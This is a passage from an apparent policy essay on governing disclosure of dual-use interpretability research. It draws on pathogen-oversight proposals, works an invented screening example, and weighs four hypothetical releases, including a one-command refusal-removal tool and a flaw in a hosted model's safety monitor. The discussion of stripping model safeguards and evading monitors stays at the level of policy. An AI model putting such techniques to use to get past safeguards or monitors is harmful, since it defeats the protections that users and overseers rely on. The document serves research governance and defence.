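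Bloomfield and colleagues draw four principles from past oversight:

- rules should be clear enough that local reviewers have little to decide for themselves
- a neutral body should enforce them, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders
- scientists should get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and be able to appeal
- the rules should cover all scientists, including those without government money

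One proposal is for Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules for pathogen data. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification.

Deadlines and appeals would suit interpretability well, because researchers who fear that a rival will publish first have a strong reason to avoid an open-ended review. A board could promise an answer within 30 days and let the researchers publish if it missed the deadline.

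A neutral judge would also be useful, because nearly everyone close to an interpretability result has an interest in it. The researchers want to publish, the model's developer may want to avoid embarrassment, and a competitor may want to embarrass the developer. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) shows that researchers can acknowledge a risk and still do little about it. Researchers recognised that their work was dual-use in 31 of 54 papers on AI agents for hacking, but in only seven of those 31 did they take a specific countermeasure, such as reporting a flaw, restricting access or giving defenders advice about AI. They recognised the risk more often in papers that released their code or prompts (19 of 27) than in papers that withheld them (12 of 27). The count is somewhat harsh, since withholding code did not qualify as a countermeasure and some papers may have had no flaw to report.

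Clear rules are harder to write for interpretability than for biology. A biologist can look up which family a virus belongs to, but there is no comparable list of dangerous features or directions. A board could still ask factual questions, such as whether the model's weights are public, whether the release includes working code, and whether that code disables a safeguard. It would also need a threshold for how capable the model is, which would go out of date quickly.

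Covering all scientists is fair, but it is the least practical of the four in interpretability. The pathogen proposal relies on new data about dangerous viruses being scarce. Producing such data takes expertise and expensive experiments, so relatively few people can do it, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues consider data a good point of control. In interpretability, anyone can compute a refusal direction from public weights, and only the more expensive artefacts, such as sparse autoencoders for a very large model, are similarly scarce.

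The exception for outbreaks has a useful equivalent in interpretability. A board should lift its restrictions on a method that attackers are already using, because secrecy then mainly keeps defenders from understanding it.

### An invented screening example

Dangerous papers are rare, which makes it hard to screen for them even with good reviewers. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 50 are of concern. Reviewers catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the others:

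correct flags = 0.80 × 50 = 40

false flags = 0.05 × 9,950 ≈ 498

share of flags that are right = 40 / (40 + 498) ≈ 7%

The reviewers correctly clear 95% of harmless papers, yet about 13 of every 14 papers they flag are harmless. If experts spent two days on each flagged paper, they would need nearly 1,100 working days to identify 40 dangerous papers, and ten others would still get through.

Now suppose that the conference reviews only papers that release code or trained artefacts for altering a safeguard in a model with public weights. Authors can answer that question without judging how dangerous their work is. Say that 400 papers meet the condition, including 45 of the 50 of concern. With equally accurate reviewers, the result is:

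correct flags = 0.80 × 45 = 36

false flags = 0.05 × 355 ≈ 18

share of flags that are right = 36 / (36 + 18) ≈ 67%

The conference catches four fewer dangerous papers but wrongly flags 480 fewer harmless ones. It misses 14 dangerous papers in all, because reviewers misjudge nine and never see the other five. A paper on evading a hosted model's monitor, for instance, would fall outside this trigger, so the conference would need a separate rule for it.

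The estimated improvement is probably too large, because the harmless papers that meet the condition look more like the dangerous ones. If reviewers wrongly flagged 20% of these harmless papers, there would be 71 false flags and only about a third of all flags would be right, which is still far better than 7%.

Hanke and colleagues suggest having at least two independent reviewers for each biological model, to make decisions more consistent. If the conference in the example reviewed all 10,000 papers but required two reviewers to agree, and their mistakes were independent, it would correctly flag 32 papers and wrongly flag about 25. More than half of the flags would be right, but 18 dangerous papers would get through. Reviewers with the same training would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

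Biology journals have avoided many false flags by flagging almost no manuscripts. Rappert reports that the publisher of *Nature* flagged 28 of 74,000. At that rate, a conference with 10,000 papers would flag about four, so it would catch at most four of the 50 dangerous papers in the example. This doesn't show that the publisher missed any, because nobody knows how many of its manuscripts deserved a flag.

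The number of harmless papers may also grow quickly. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, warn that manuscripts written with AI already arrive faster than people can review them. If the conference received 20,000 papers and still only 50 were of concern, broad screening would produce nearly 1,000 false flags, and only 4% of all flags would be correct. That share would fall less with a narrow trigger, provided that few of the additional papers met it.

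### Four hypothetical releases

A board that found a paper worth examining would still have to decide what to do with it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well models resist attempts to get past their safeguards, recommends weighing how severe a weakness is, whether it carries over to other models and whether someone can patch it. It also distinguishes between documenting a weakness and greatly reducing the effort needed to exploit it. The table applies five similar questions to four invented releases.

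| Release | What does it add? | Who can use it? | Can a fix come first? | Can anyone recall it? | Who should judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper explaining refusal in an old open model | Little for attackers, since the basic method is public | Researchers | Only for future models | No | The researchers, using a checklist |
| Sparse autoencoders for a current open model | Saved computing time and finer control | People who can read and change activations | Only for future models | No | An outside expert who can test them |
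| A tool that removes refusals with one command | Convenience, and perhaps access to models that resist older tools | Almost anyone with suitable hardware | Only for future models | A platform can remove the page but not the copies | An independent board, then the platforms |
| A flaw in a hosted model's monitor | A way past a safeguard that attackers may not know | Anyone with an account, if the details are public | Yes | No, but a repair makes it obsolete | The researchers and the provider, with an outside arbiter |

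People on every side of the debate would probably publish the paper on the old model. A prior review board might first ask whether the explanation also applies to current models, particularly ones designed to resist abliteration. If it did, the paper would add much more than its title suggested, and a supporter of staged disclosure would want the developers of those models to see it first.

The positions on disclosing the monitor's flaw differ mainly on timing. A strict supporter of openness would publish at once so that customers know the monitor is unreliable. A supporter of staged disclosure would give the provider a fixed period to repair it and then publish, perhaps without the exact prompts. A supporter of closed circulation might never share the details beyond a group of providers and trusted researchers. Staged disclosure has the best case here, because the provider can repair every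 user's version and can't hide the problem past the deadline.

The sparse autoencoders are a closer call. A supporter of openness would release them, since small auditors can't afford to train their own. With restricted access, vetted users would get them first while someone tested whether they made attacks easier than abliteration already does. A closed network would keep them if the model was very capable. Restriction could work better here than for a refusal direction, because an attacker would have to spend a lot to replace the autoencoders. But the same expense would hurt auditors who were denied access. On current evidence, removing features is a harder and less reliable attack than removing a direction, so restriction would probably hurt auditors more than attackers. For a model with the abilities of GLM-5.3, an outside test would be more convincing than a self-assessment like the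 one in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*.

Even supporters of openness would disagree about releasing the one-command tool. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, would presumably release it. Someone who defends publication on the grounds that it adds no new risk would first have to compare the tool with what already exists. Heretic is already advertised as offering "fully automatic censorship removal", according to *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026), so a near copy would add little risk, while a tool that defeated the newest defences would add a great deal. A supporter of restricted access would give such a tool to developers for testing before they released a model, and a review board would probably refuse public release.

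Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept the existence of similar work as a reason to publish the tool. They ask researchers to consider "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Their rule guards against small increases in risk that add up, but it can lead a board to overestimate what a single refusal would achieve while Heretic remains available. A board could allow near copies of existing tools and still refuse one that worked on models those tools could not edit.
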